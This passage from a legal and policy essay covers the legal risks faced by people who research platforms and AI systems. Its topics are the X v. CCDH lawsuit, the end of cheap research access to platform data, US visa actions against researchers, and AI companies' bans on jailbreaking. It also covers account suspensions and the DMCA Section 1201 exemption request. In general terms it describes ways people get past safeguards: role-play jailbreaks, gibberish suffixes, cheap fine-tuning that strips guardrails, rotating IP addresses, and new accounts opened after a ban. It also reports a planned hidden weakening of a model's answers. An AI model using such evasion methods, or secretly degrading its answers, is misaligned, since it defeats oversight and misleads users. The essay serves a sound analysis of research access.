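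### X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate

In July 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that publishes reports on hate speech and misinformation. That February, four months after Elon Musk bought Twitter, CCDH had estimated that ten accounts he had reinstated would bring the company up to $19 million a year in advertising revenue. X alleged that CCDH had misused improperly obtained data to scare off advertisers, which cost the company at least tens of millions of dollars.

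The dispute involved two sources of data. For the February report, CCDH's staff gathered posts with SNScrape, a program that works through Twitter's search function. In 2019 CCDH had accepted Twitter's terms of service, which banned scraping without the company's consent. For two earlier publications, CCDH used Brandwatch, a firm that licenses Twitter's data and sells tools to analyze it. CCDH was not a Brandwatch customer, and X alleged that CCDH had logged in with credentials borrowed from a Dutch foundation that was.

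X brought four claims against CCDH: breach of contract over the scraping, a CFAA violation over the Brandwatch login, interference with Brandwatch's contract with X, and inducing Brandwatch to break that contract. X did not sue for defamation, which would have required X to show that CCDH had published something false.

In March 2024, Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* (2024), writing that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". He struck the three state-law claims under California's anti-SLAPP statute, which lets a defendant ask for an early ruling. A SLAPP, or strategic lawsuit against public participation, is a weak case that someone brings mainly to burden a critic.

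The first question is whether the claims arise from speech on a public issue. X argued that they arose from how CCDH took the data. Breyer replied that collecting data for a report is newsgathering, which California law protects as part of free speech. He also noted that the alleged losses came from advertisers who paused their spending because of what CCDH published. X's lawyers conceded that they had not alleged any damages that would exist if CCDH had scraped the posts and thrown them away. Goldman explains in *Court Says Twitter Misused Litigation to Punish Defendants for Their Speech* that the label a company puts on its claim does not matter to this kind of motion.

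Judge Breyer then considered whether X would probably win. Damages for breach of contract normally cover only losses the parties could have foreseen when they made the contract. In 2019, CCDH had no reason to expect that Musk would buy the company, let banned users return and lose advertisers over a report about their return. X's lawyers answered that the terms had always allowed for policy changes. Breyer thought this argument would make every change foreseeable and the rule meaningless.

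The anti-SLAPP statute does not apply to federal claims, so the judge considered the computer-fraud claim separately and dismissed it too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that filed a brief for CCDH, wrote that he was right to see both theories as complaints about criticism.

The ruling gives researchers only limited protection. Breyer did not decide whether CCDH had broken its contract, or whether a ban on scraping for public-interest research is contrary to public policy. X lost on the contract claim because of the damages it chose to seek. A platform that could show direct costs, such as the expense of extra servers, would have a better case against a careless scraper. In November 2024, X also added a clause to its terms of service under which anyone who accesses more than a million posts in a day owes it $15,000 per million. Such a clause fixes the compensation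 in advance, so the company doesn't have to prove what it lost. CCDH would still have a good argument that the amount is a penalty, which courts may refuse to enforce.

X appealed, arguing that its claims concerned "data security" rather than speech, according to MediaPost's *Hate Speech Researchers Fight Musk Bid To Revive Suit*. The Ninth Circuit heard oral argument on September 30, 2026, and has not yet ruled, according to the Knight Institute's page on *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*. The institute, the EFF and the American Civil Liberties Union have asked the judges to reject the contract claim on a ground that Breyer did not decide, which is that public policy bars a company from using its terms to shut down public-interest research. A ruling on that ground would help researchers far more than a second ruling about damages.

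Even after a clear win in California, a nonprofit could still be sued elsewhere. In November 2023 X sued Media Matters, another watchdog, for reporting that major brands' ads had appeared next to neo-Nazi posts. It also sued the group for defamation in Ireland over an article. A California judge ordered X to stop pursuing the Irish case, but the Ninth Circuit lifted the order in December 2025. Varona (2025) reports in *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules* that Media Matters had waited too long to try to move the dispute to California.

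### The end of cheap data

Scraping attracts lawsuits partly because it is a substitute for data that a platform could provide. For years Twitter gave researchers more access than any other large platform. From January 2021, an academic whose application it approved could collect 10 million posts a month for free through its API. This access led researchers to study Twitter far out of proportion to its size.

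In February 2023 Twitter announced that free access would end. The new basic plan cost $100 a month and covered 10,000 posts. A later plan offered a million posts for $5,000 a month, and contracts for large users reportedly started at $42,000 a month. A team that had been using its full academic allowance would have needed one of those contracts, costing at least $504,000 a year.

Musk said he restricted access to Twitter's data because scammers were abusing the free service. In July 2023 he also limited how many posts people could read in a day, blaming companies that were scraping the site aggressively, some of them to train AI models. Twitter made money from this data and could reasonably charge other businesses for it, but it could have kept its academic program and charged everyone else. The academic users had already gone through an application process and were easy to tell apart from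 spammers and AI developers.

Later that year the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a membership group for people who study technology companies, surveyed 167 academic and civil society researchers at the request of Reuters. They reported 30 canceled projects, 47 stalled projects and 27 that had moved to other platforms. Another 47 were still running, although some of those teams expected trouble collecting new data. Most respondents feared that X might sue them over their findings or their use of its data.

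These figures are the best available count, but the sample was not random. The coalition campaigns for access, and researchers whose work had suffered had more reason to respond, so the survey cannot show what share of all Twitter research stopped. It also leaves out projects that nobody proposed because they were clearly too expensive, which would make the true loss larger.

Facebook gradually restricted CrowdTangle, a tool it bought in 2016 that showed how many likes, shares and comments public posts received. Journalists used it to publish lists of the most popular posts, which right-wing commentators often dominated. Facebook replied that engagement was a poor guide to what most people saw, and that reach, the number of people who see a post, gave a different picture. AlgorithmWatch objected that Facebook did not publish figures such as reach, so outsiders could not check the claim. The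 company broke up the CrowdTangle team in 2021 and closed the tool to new users in 2022.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, closed CrowdTangle on August 14, 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, adds comment search and view counts, which researchers had wanted for years, but access is much narrower. Academics and nonprofit researchers have to apply through a center at the University of Michigan, and most commercial news organizations are not eligible. Approved users must analyze much of the data inside a secure environment that Meta controls.

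The secure environment would make a repeat of Cambridge Analytica difficult because nobody can take a copy of the full data, but it also makes it harder for a second team to check a result. It suits slow academic work far better than a newsroom tracking a rumor in the week before an election. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act now entitles some researchers to data from large platforms, even if the company doesn't want to provide it.

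### Government action against platform researchers

CCDH soon faced opposition from the US government as well as X. In December 2025 the State Department moved to deport its chief executive, Imran Ahmed, a British citizen and lawful permanent resident of the United States.

Officials had been pressuring platform researchers for several years. In 2023 a House subcommittee subpoenaed the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university program that studied disinformation, on the theory that its research was a form of censorship. The observatory lost its funding and leadership under pressure from the inquiry, broad document demands and private lawsuits, and then wound down, as the US District Court for the District of Columbia recounts in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026).

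On May 28, 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a policy of refusing visas to foreigners responsible for censoring protected expression in the United States. An internal memo extended it to those "complicit in" censorship and to close relatives. Most of the memo's examples were acts of foreign governments, such as threatening to arrest people for posts on American platforms or fining the platforms. In July, the State Department revoked the visas of a Brazilian Supreme Court justice and several of his colleagues and relatives.

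The policy widened in December, when, according to press reports, a cable told consular officers to examine the résumés, LinkedIn profiles and media appearances of people applying for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. Officers were to look for work on misinformation, fact-checking, content moderation, compliance, or trust and safety, and to try to find applicants with such experience ineligible. These categories could also cover people who test AI products. For example, a foreign researcher who measures how often chatbots give voters false information is arguably working on misinformation.

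On December 23 Rubio barred five Europeans from the United States, saying they had led efforts to coerce American platforms into suppressing views they opposed. One was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had warned Musk about penalties under European law. The others were Ahmed, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and two leaders of HateAid, a German nonprofit that helps victims of online abuse. The activities the department held against them included a petition to give researchers access to platform data.

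Ahmed sued, and a federal judge in New York temporarily blocked the government from detaining him (JURIST, *US federal judge blocks deportation bid against online disinformation researcher Imran Ahmed*, 2025).

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research brought a broader challenge in March 2026. The group formed in 2022, after Facebook demanded that the NYU team abandon its study, and now has about 500 members in 47 countries, including CCDH and the Global Disinformation Index. According to Law360's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), the government responded that the coalition could not sue because it had suffered no injury.

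The government's lawyers also argued that the policy covered only people who helped foreign governments censor Americans, and that someone with no such connection who simply argued for more moderation had "nothing to fear". Judge James Boasberg asked how this applied to the people named in December, and the lawyers could not tie any of the private researchers or nonprofit leaders to a foreign government's power. He accepted that the United States may act against foreign officials who use their authority to suppress speech in the country. But he found that most of what the department had done burdened private research and advocacy on one side of a public debate, while foreigners who called for less moderation had no comparable reason to worry.

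On July 14, 2026, Boasberg ruled that the policy probably violated the First Amendment and stayed it. The stay suspends the policy's legal force while the case continues and is not limited to the coalition's members. Boasberg did not decide whether any of the five may enter or remain in the country. He also denied the coalition's request for a broad order against retaliation because, with the policy suspended, he found too little evidence of a concrete threat.

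The case contains unusually detailed evidence of a chilling effect. Some members asked the coalition to remove their names from its website, and foreign members would no longer sign its annual report on the state of their field. Several who live in the United States skipped its 2025 summit in Berlin because they feared they would not be let back in. Emma Briant, a British scholar at Notre Dame, testified that she censored her own writing and considered the risk of detention even when invited to speak within the United States. The coalition suspended its American events and shelved workshops on data access.

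All of this evidence comes from a plaintiff that had to show harm to sue, and the court record does not show how many of the 500 members changed their research. But the statements are specific and were made under oath, and some of the behavior they describe hurt members professionally. Boasberg considered the fear reasonable because the department had already acted against the leaders of two member organizations and said it was ready to expand its list.

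The policy was still suspended in late October 2026. The Knight Institute, whose lawyers represent the coalition, reports in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026) that the judge had partly granted a request to clarify his order and asked both sides for further argument.

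## AI companies' terms of service and account bans

Facebook and X mostly used their terms of service against people who collected data. AI companies also restrict what a user may ask for, so an auditor can break their rules with a single prompt, even if she registers under her real name and copies nothing.

### How a rule against misuse also forbids testing

Companies write usage policies to stop people from using a model to cause harm. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, prohibits asking for methods of suicide or self-harm. Because this rule covers the request as well as the reply, the researcher described earlier, who sent a chatbot two hundred jailbreaks about self-harm, would violate it even if the model refused every time.

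Companies also prohibit attempts to get past a model's safeguards, whatever the subject. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) ban "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". Anthropic bans jailbreaking and other ways of intentionally bypassing its guardrails, unless it has authorized the user beforehand. It invites users to report harmful outputs, but they need this authorization to search for them with a jailbreak.

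AI companies have a good reason to be strict, because they can see what a user types but not why. If they made exceptions for good intentions, criminals would claim to have them too. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, by the computer scientist Peter Henderson and the law professor Mark Lemley, notes that OpenAI has caught foreign adversaries using its models for disinformation campaigns.

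But the same rules cover tests whose results the public needs. Henderson and other researchers showed that a customer could remove the safety guardrails from a version of ChatGPT by spending less than a dollar on OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which adapts a model to new data. An outsider repeating that test on a current model would need OpenAI's permission. Henderson and Lemley also report that models answered requests for medical, legal and financial advice even though their makers' policies restricted it. Outsiders could discover this only by making the requests.

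### How companies enforce their policies

Anthropic's automated filters can block a reply immediately, which does not necessarily mean that the user broke a rule. The company also monitors accounts for violations. If it suspects one, it may warn the user, slow or limit their access, or suspend or close their account, but it does not promise to give a warning first.

Anthropic tells researchers who receive free credits through its AI for Science program that it will take action when an organization's prompts reach its "violation rate thresholds", but it does not specify those thresholds in the program's description. A rule based on violation rates will tend to catch red teamers sooner than most misusers, because nearly every prompt in a red-teaming session may be a deliberate violation, while a fraudster can mix a few bad requests with ordinary ones.

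OpenAI also uses automated detection and can revoke access, according to *Our commitment to community safety*. Its *Terms of Use* (2026), in effect since January 1, allow it to suspend or close an account if it determines that the user broke the rules or that their use could cause "risk or harm to OpenAI, our users, or anyone else". The terms do not specify whether bad publicity counts as harm to OpenAI. Suspended users can appeal to the support team, and OpenAI refunds payments only if the law requires it.

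These rules affect some people who are simply curious. In 2024 OpenAI began threatening to ban users who tried to trick a new model into revealing its hidden reasoning, the text it generates while working toward an answer. The company's current policy prohibits trying to extract this reasoning by circumventing safeguards. An auditor might want the reasoning to check whether a model's explanation for an answer matches how the model reached it.

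According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. In the previous six months, it had banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. Reversals therefore rose from about 3% of appeals to about 11%.

These figures provide little information about researchers, because Anthropic does not count them separately and the totals include people who used Claude from unsupported countries. Mistakes do seem common enough for an appeal to be worth filing, but the figures can't show how often the company bans people wrongly, because only about 3.5% of banned users appealed and those with a good case were probably more likely to do so.

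A banned researcher has few ways around the ban. Anthropic forbids her to open a new account or use an existing one, and it forbids anyone else to give her access, so a colleague who lends her a login also breaks the policy. She loses the account for her other work too, which may be unrelated to safety testing.

### The 2024 survey of seven companies

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues published a comparison of how seven companies treated outside testers. It covered OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude 2, Meta's Llama 2, Cohere's Command, Inflection's chatbot model and the image generator Midjourney v6. They checked whether each company offered a public API, access to more than a model's final outputs, a program for researchers, a bug bounty (a reward for reporting security flaws) and a legal safe harbor. They also checked whether each company explained how it enforced its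 usage policy, told users why it had acted against them, and let them appeal.

All seven companies had usage policies, but only OpenAI and Anthropic described their enforcement in much detail. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement actions. The team found an appeals process at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Only OpenAI and Meta gave access beyond final outputs. OpenAI revealed scores for the model's five most likely next tokens, and Meta released the weights. The bug bounties covered traditional security problems, such as getting into someone else's account, but not jailbreaks or hateful output.

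Cohere's usage policy was unusual in allowing deliberate attacks on its API, provided that the tester reported any prohibited output immediately and used it only to document the attack responsibly. So at least one company thought it could forbid misuse and still permit testing without approving each tester first.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, with the most at Midjourney. Most of the details were withheld to protect the researchers' identities, so in most cases outsiders cannot check what the researchers did or why the companies suspended their accounts.

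Longpre and colleagues drew their other evidence from informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues. Researchers described choosing milder tests to avoid trouble, or sharing results only with close contacts. Many had the impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into the company's research program. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that they heard only from people who had decided to do safety research, and so missed anyone the rules had deterred entirely. They were also campaigning for better protection, which may have influenced which experiences they thought worth reporting. They did include evidence against their own case, such as the observation that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax.

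The survey is good evidence that company practices in early 2024 were inconsistent and hard to predict. It doesn't show how many researchers lost accounts or gave up projects, and it is now nearly three years old.

### Midjourney's bans

The best-documented suspensions are Reid Southen's. Southen, a film concept artist who later joined Longpre and colleagues as a co-author, tested in December 2023 whether Midjourney's new version 6 would reproduce copyrighted films, and posted images that closely resembled scenes from them. The technology site The Decoder tried the same simple technique, asking for movie screenshots of Gandalf from *The Lord of the Rings*, and some of the resulting images looked close to the originals.

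The Decoder's *Midjourney will find you and collect that money* reports Southen's account that Midjourney then banned him, deleted images and removed him from its chat server. He told Xfire that other people were posting similar images and that the company had singled him out because he had criticized it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who worked with him on the copyright tests, called the ban retaliation.

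Southen opened new accounts to continue, and Midjourney repeatedly suspended him without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars. Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it harder for him to return. In January 2024 Marcus and Southen published their results in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, under a headline about generative AI's "visual plagiarism problem".

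Midjourney also changed its terms, which Southen says happened within 48 hours of his reports. DailyAI's *Midjourney V6 criticized for being too good at copying* (2023) describes a new rule against even trying to use the service to violate intellectual property rights. In the terms dated December 22, 2023, Midjourney also warned anyone whose deliberate infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

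Both rules could apply to a tester who generates a film still to prove that the model can produce one. According to Henderson and Lemley, Midjourney removed the warning after researchers objected that it would discourage their work.

Midjourney could argue that it banned Southen for producing infringing images, and he had no way to see how it treated other users who did the same. Two other cases suggest that publicity at least drew the company's attention. According to the Daily Dot, a Canadian user named Boucher lost his account less than 24 hours after an article appeared about a flaw he had found by accident. He asked for a refund and an explanation but had received neither when The Debrief reported on the case.

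In 2023 a user named Brown made realistic pictures of politicians cheating on their wives, to show how AI could help blackmailers. Futurism reports that Midjourney banned him only after he posted them on Reddit. The company had a stronger case against Brown, because his images could have damaged real people. But if it mainly learns of violations from the news, it will more often ban testers who publish than users who keep quiet, even if it doesn't mean to punish critics.

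The problem Southen had reported persisted. In 2025 Disney and Universal sued Midjourney for copyright infringement, and most of their 110-page complaint is examples of allegedly infringing images, as the programmer Simon Willison noted. Midjourney now reserves the right to ban a user "at any time, and for any reason", according to ConductAtlas' *Midjourney Terms of Service*.

A ban can also extend beyond the person who caused it. Midjourney banned every employee of its rival Stability AI after suspecting one of them of trying to scrape prompts and images in bulk (OSnews). A university could similarly lose access because of one student's automated test.

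### What OpenAI and Anthropic forbid now

OpenAI's current usage policies took effect on November 20, 2026. Anthropic's took effect on November 12, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | No unsolicited safety testing or circumventing of safeguards | No jailbreaking or prompt injection without prior authorization |
| Automated use | No programmatic extraction from consumer services; API customers may extract data as the service permits | No automated account creation; in 2024, no scraping beyond what the terms allowed |
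| Training other models | No use of outputs to train substitutes for OpenAI's models, with some contractual exceptions | No use of outputs to train any AI model without prior authorization |
| Exceptions | Case by case, for approved partners | Verification programs for some cybersecurity and life-science work |
| Bug bounty in 2024 | Security flaws | Jailbreaks, by invitation |
| Appeals | Yes | Yes |

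OpenAI does not define "unsolicited safety testing" in the policy, and the same document allows "model evaluation and benchmarking" within its rules. Checking whether ChatGPT knows when the polls close looks like permitted evaluation, and using a jailbreak to get instructions for a weapon is clearly forbidden. Posing as an anxious teenager to see what medical advice the chatbot gives could fall into either category. An auditor who does this may also have to break OpenAI's rule that users register with accurate information.

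The ban on programmatic extraction affects large audits most. An auditor with ten thousand questions can send them legally through the API, but the answers may differ from what people see in the ChatGPT app. Anthropic raised this kind of objection to the voting test described earlier. If OpenAI raised it against an API study, the auditor would have to break the terms to respond by running her script on the app.

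Both companies restrict training on their models' outputs, mainly to stop competitors from copying the models cheaply. OpenAI's restriction also covers outputs from an evaluation that someone later uses or supplies as training material. An auditor who publishes thousands of ChatGPT's answers so that others can check her results probably doesn't violate this rule, since she isn't trying to train a competitor. But the wording is broad enough that a cautious university lawyer might advise her to keep the data private.

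A company can also build such restrictions into the model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it planned to limit the model's help with developing competing AI models and not tell users. After researchers objected, the company said it would make the limits visible (WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Hidden limits could have led outside testers to underestimate how well Fable 5 does AI research, because they would have mistaken deliberately weakened answers for the model's best.

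Anonymous testing is becoming harder too. Anthropic may now ask consumers to verify their identity, which can involve storing a scan of an official ID and a template of the user's face, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*. Business and API customers are exempt. Identity checks help keep out banned users and foreign copiers, but they would also stop an auditor from posing as different people through multiple test accounts.

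In 2024, Google's terms for the Gemini API similarly prohibited developing competing models and trying to extract the model itself. The license for Meta's open-weight Llama 2 barred developers from using the model's output to improve other language models, but Meta dropped this restriction with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. A researcher who has downloaded Llama can test it on her own computer without an account that Meta could close. Longpre and colleagues give this as a reason for Llama's popularity with red teamers, although many would rather test systems that millions of people use.

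### Access programs for approved researchers

Most programs for researchers subsidize access but don't exempt them from the rules. Anthropic offers free API credits for AI safety and alignment research through its External Researcher Access Program, but no access to unreleased models. It also provides up to $50,000 in credits per project through its AI for Science program, and tells recipients that they are not exempt from the usage policy. OpenAI subsidizes access through its Researcher Access Program and encourages early-stage researchers and those with limited funds to apply.

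Anthropic's Claude blocks some legitimate cybersecurity work by default, such as checking whether a software flaw is exploitable, because attackers do the same thing. Security professionals can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to have these blocks adjusted. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards* describes three tiers, called Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Organizations that use the API or the enterprise plan can apply for any of them, while independent researchers can apply for Defense Access.

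Anthropic decides who can join its Cyber Verification Program. Its September 2026 approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!*, limits the permission to one organization and the uses described in its application. Anthropic continues to monitor the account and may narrow or revoke the permission. It still blocks approved users from some work, including mass data theft and systems for controlling hacked computers. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* allow it to end a customer's access to such a program with whatever notice the program's own terms provide, if any.

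Helton reports in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* that Anthropic approved him within just a few days. He thought the remaining ban on writing ransomware was more a suggestion than a firm technical control.

The program helps people use Claude to test other systems, but does not authorize them to test Claude itself. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* states that the usage policy still applies in full after approval, so jailbreaking remains banned. A security firm can therefore get permission to use Claude to attack a consenting client's network, but would need separate authorization to test whether a jailbreak makes Claude attack a network without consent.

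Anthropic has a similar verification program for the life sciences. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, it also sells a team plan for scientists, but a principal investigator at an academic or nonprofit research institution must register. The plan does not lift the limits on biology and chemistry. A journalist who wanted to check whether Claude gives dangerous advice about pathogens would not qualify.

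OpenAI says it grants exceptions to its usage policies case by case, after reviewing the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards. The example it gives is national security and law enforcement work rather than independent research.

Some screening is necessary, because a model that helps a verified tester develop an attack could help a criminal do the same. But when the company does the screening, auditors whose findings could harm it must ask for its approval and tell it what they plan to test. They may also have to let it read their prompts. For some models, Anthropic reserves the right to keep and review what customers send, even if it had previously agreed not to store their data.

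### Whether a court would enforce the terms

As of late 2024, no AI company had sued anyone for damages or an injunction for breaking its usage restrictions, according to Henderson and Lemley. They argue that companies have reason to hesitate because copyright may not help them. A software maker can often enforce a license through copyright law, because a customer who breaks certain conditions loses permission to copy the program. But a chatbot's replies have no human author, so the company probably has no copyright in them. OpenAI's terms also transfer any rights it has in the output to the user. Model weights also come from an automated process and may be too functional for copyright to protect.

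The company could sue for breach of contract instead. But federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims, and courts in parts of the country won't enforce a contract that forbids copying what copyright law leaves free to copy. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it. If a tester posts a chatbot's answers online and a stranger trains a model on them, the stranger never accepted the company's terms. Clauses that bar competition may also conflict with antitrust law.

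These arguments help someone who reuses a model's outputs more than they help a red teamer. A red teamer with an account has accepted the terms, and a ban on jailbreaking restricts how she uses the company's service, not what she copies. LinkedIn's victory over hiQ shows that a court may enforce such a contract.

She would have a better defense on damages. Two hundred prompts cost a large company almost nothing to process, and the harm that concerns it is more likely to come from her published findings. In X's case against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the judge refused to award damages for that kind of loss for breach of contract. The company could still ask a court to order her to stop. OpenAI's terms send most disputes to private arbitration, but make an exception for court orders against "unauthorized use or abuse".

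OpenAI has used its terms in court to attack evidence against it. In February 2024, it accused the New York Times of having "hacked" ChatGPT, partly on the grounds that the newspaper's prompts violated those terms. OpenAI also called the results, in which ChatGPT reproduced Times articles, "highly anomalous".

OpenAI had a reasonable point that unusual prompts can't show how often ordinary users receive copied articles. That limits what the test proves, but it isn't a reason to treat the testing as misconduct. In April 2025 the judge allowed the main copyright claims to proceed without deciding whether the prompts amounted to hacking.

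Henderson and Lemley see a downside if the terms proved unenforceable, because companies would have less power to stop harmful uses of their models, such as making fake intimate images. They want legislatures to ban harmful uses directly, and companies to rely more on technical measures than on contracts. The second suggestion could make things worse for auditors, who already lose access mainly through technical measures.

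Because an AI company runs the servers, it can close an account on its own judgment, without going to court to prove a breach or a loss. The user has to challenge the decision afterward. If an OpenAI customer did so and won, the terms would limit her compensation to $100 or what she had paid for the service in the previous year, whichever was greater, unless the law required more.

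## Copyright law's ban on circumvention and the 2024 exemption request

Under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), an AI company can seek $200 to $2,500 from a tester for each act of circumvention, without proving a loss. If it sued for breach of contract, it would have to prove what the breach cost it. If every jailbreak counted as one act of circumvention, a researcher who sent a chatbot two hundred of them could owe between $40,000 and $500,000. In 2023 a petitioner asked the US government for an exemption to protect AI researchers from Section 1201 claims. The government refused in October 2024, mainly because it doubted that the section applied to their work.

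### What Section 1201 prohibits

Congress passed the DMCA in 1998, when it feared that near-perfect digital copies would make piracy much easier. Section 1201 makes it illegal to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to" a copyrighted work. The encryption on a DVD is one such measure. Without an exemption, a teacher who breaks it to show her class a short clip violates Section 1201, even if copyright law allows her to use the clip.

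Under the statute, to circumvent a measure is to descramble or decrypt a work, or to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" the measure, without the copyright owner's authority. A measure effectively controls access if, in its ordinary operation, it requires a person to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the owner's authority, to reach the work. A password prompt meets this definition because the password is the information a person has to apply.

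The DMCA has permanent exceptions for a few activities, including encryption research and security testing. It also lets the Librarian of Congress grant temporary exemptions every three years for particular uses of particular classes of works. The Librarian acts on a recommendation from the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office and must first consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. The first round, in 2000, produced two exemptions. In 2024 the Register recommended more than two dozen.

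People who want an exemption have to prove four things:

- The class includes works under copyright.
- Their intended use is probably lawful under copyright law, for example as fair use.
- Section 1201, rather than something else, is what gets in their way.
- The harm is substantial, and is happening now or will probably happen within three years.

The standard is "more likely than not", and the Register does not give petitioners the benefit of the doubt on whether a use is lawful. The evidence must be "real, tangible, and concrete", according to her recommendations in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024).

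An exemption does not release anyone from a contract or from another law, such as the CFAA. It covers only a person's own act of circumvention. Section 1201 separately bans supplying tools for circumvention, and the Librarian has no power to lift that ban.

One of the temporary exemptions covers good-faith security research on computer programs. The researcher must have lawfully acquired the device she tests or have authorization from the system's owner or operator. The exemption suits someone who buys a router and looks for flaws in it. It is much less useful for testing a chatbot on a company's servers without the company's consent, and a chatbot's racial bias may not count as a security flaw.

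### The petition and its opponents

Jonathan Weiss filed the original petition, which asked for an exemption to research bias in generative AI models. He did not propose regulatory wording or take part in the hearings. Other supporters made most of the arguments: HackerOne, the policy firm OpenPolicy, a group of academics that included Shayne Longpre and Kevin Klyman, and the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for security research. They broadened the request from bias to "AI trustworthiness research", which also covered outputs such as synthetic sexual images and copied works.

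They argued that AI companies block research by revoking accounts, limiting queries and filtering prompts, and that a researcher who gets around any of these barriers might violate Section 1201. They also argued that such research copies very little and is fair use. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner sent letters stressing the value of research into AI safety and trustworthiness.

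Three sets of opponents replied: ACT | The App Association, a trade group for app developers; DVD CCA and AACS LA, which license the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs; and Joint Creators II, a coalition of copyright owners. No AI company filed an opposition in its own name.

Much of the opposition concerned the breadth of the request. The supporters' draft covered programs on any device "on which an AI system operates". The disc licensors pointed out that manufacturers were adding AI to Blu-ray players, so a researcher might claim a right to break the players' copy protection. ACT and Joint Creators II also thought it was too early for an exemption while Congress and federal agencies were still working out rules for AI.

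Joint Creators II and the disc licensors argued more convincingly that the supporters had not identified a technical measure that protected an AI model or explained how they would circumvent it. In their view, the researchers were stopped by the companies' terms of use, which the Copyright Office has no power to override.

The Register, Shira Perlmutter, first narrowed the request to generative AI systems that a company runs on its own servers and offers over the internet. Nearly all the supporters' examples concerned such services, including ChatGPT and Midjourney. Supporters also cited some research on models that anyone can download, but no case in which Section 1201 had hindered it.

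She also dropped a requirement in the supporters' own draft for authorization from the system's owner or operator. A tester who has the company's permission doesn't need an exemption, so for online services the requirement would have defeated the exemption's purpose.

The Register mostly agreed with the supporters on the first two requirements. She thought at least some of the software around an AI model was probably under copyright, and the research was probably lawful. She wrote that if a company could establish an infringement claim at all, all four fair use factors would favor the researchers. The petition failed because she did not think Section 1201 was stopping the researchers.

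### New accounts and borrowed logins

The Register agreed that a login system is a classic access control. But the supporters described banned researchers who opened a new account with a different credit card and phone number, or used a colleague's account, rather than anyone breaking into a login system.

A researcher who does this enters the credentials the login page requires. Most district courts that had considered the question had held that using valid credentials is not circumvention, even without permission to use them. In *I.M.S. Inquiry Management Systems v. Berkshire Information Systems* (2004), a federal court in New York found that a company that entered a valid password had not bypassed the login system. The Register followed these cases but added that she was not approving the conduct, only finding it outside Section 1201.

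On this reading, the banned researcher in the earlier hypothetical does not violate Section 1201 by opening a new account, though she may still face risk under the company's terms and the CFAA.

### Delays between queries

A rate limit restricts how many queries a user can send in a given period. One of the two ways supporters mentioned to deal with a rate limit is backoff, in which a program that receives an error message waits before retrying, and waits longer after each further error. The Register noted that OpenAI's documentation recommended backoff and supplied sample code. She concluded that a tester who slows down is complying with the limit, not circumventing it.

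The second method is to send queries from a changing set of internet addresses, so that they seem to come from different users. The Register had little evidence about this method and relied on *CouponCabin v. Savings.com* (2016). In that case, a federal court in Indiana rejected a Section 1201 claim against people who got around a block on certain internet providers, because they could reach the same site through other providers.

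She also gave a broader reason for both methods, that an access control requires users to supply something before they get in, while a rate limit only requires them to limit their queries. NTIA reached the same result on the ground that a rate limit takes effect only after a person has lawfully gained access to the program. This is a good reason to treat rate limits as outside the ban. Without it, the finding on changing addresses would be much weaker than the one on backoff, because a tester who disguises their queries is trying to avoid the limit, and the statute uses the word "avoid".

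### Jailbreak prompts

The third barrier the supporters cited was the safeguards that keep a model from producing harmful output. The Register sorted them into filters on prompts and replies, hidden instructions from the company, and additional training that makes the model less likely to write objectionable text.

She found that none of these is an access control, because users can get an answer without supplying a key or completing a process. An almost unlimited variety of prompts gets through. The boundary is also unreliable. In one study in the record, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even though the researchers had not tried to evade them.

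The Register then concluded, on the evidence she had, that a jailbreak would not be circumvention even if the safeguards did control access. One paper in the record described a chatbot that refused a question about malware but answered it as part of a role-play. The system seemed to process that prompt like any other, so the tester had defeated the purpose of the safeguard without disabling it.

Of the examples, adding a string of gibberish to a forbidden request came closest to ordinary circumvention. She thought even this might not impair the model's training any more than a clever sentence does. She had similar doubts about fine-tuning, because researchers had shown that customers can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by training it on harmless data.

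Her first ground is the stronger one. A tester who words a prompt so that a filter won't catch it has, in ordinary English, avoided the filter. But the filter affects what the chatbot writes, and the tester has the same access to the underlying software whether the chatbot answers or refuses. The disc licensors made this point against the petition, but a jailbreaker could also use it as a defense.

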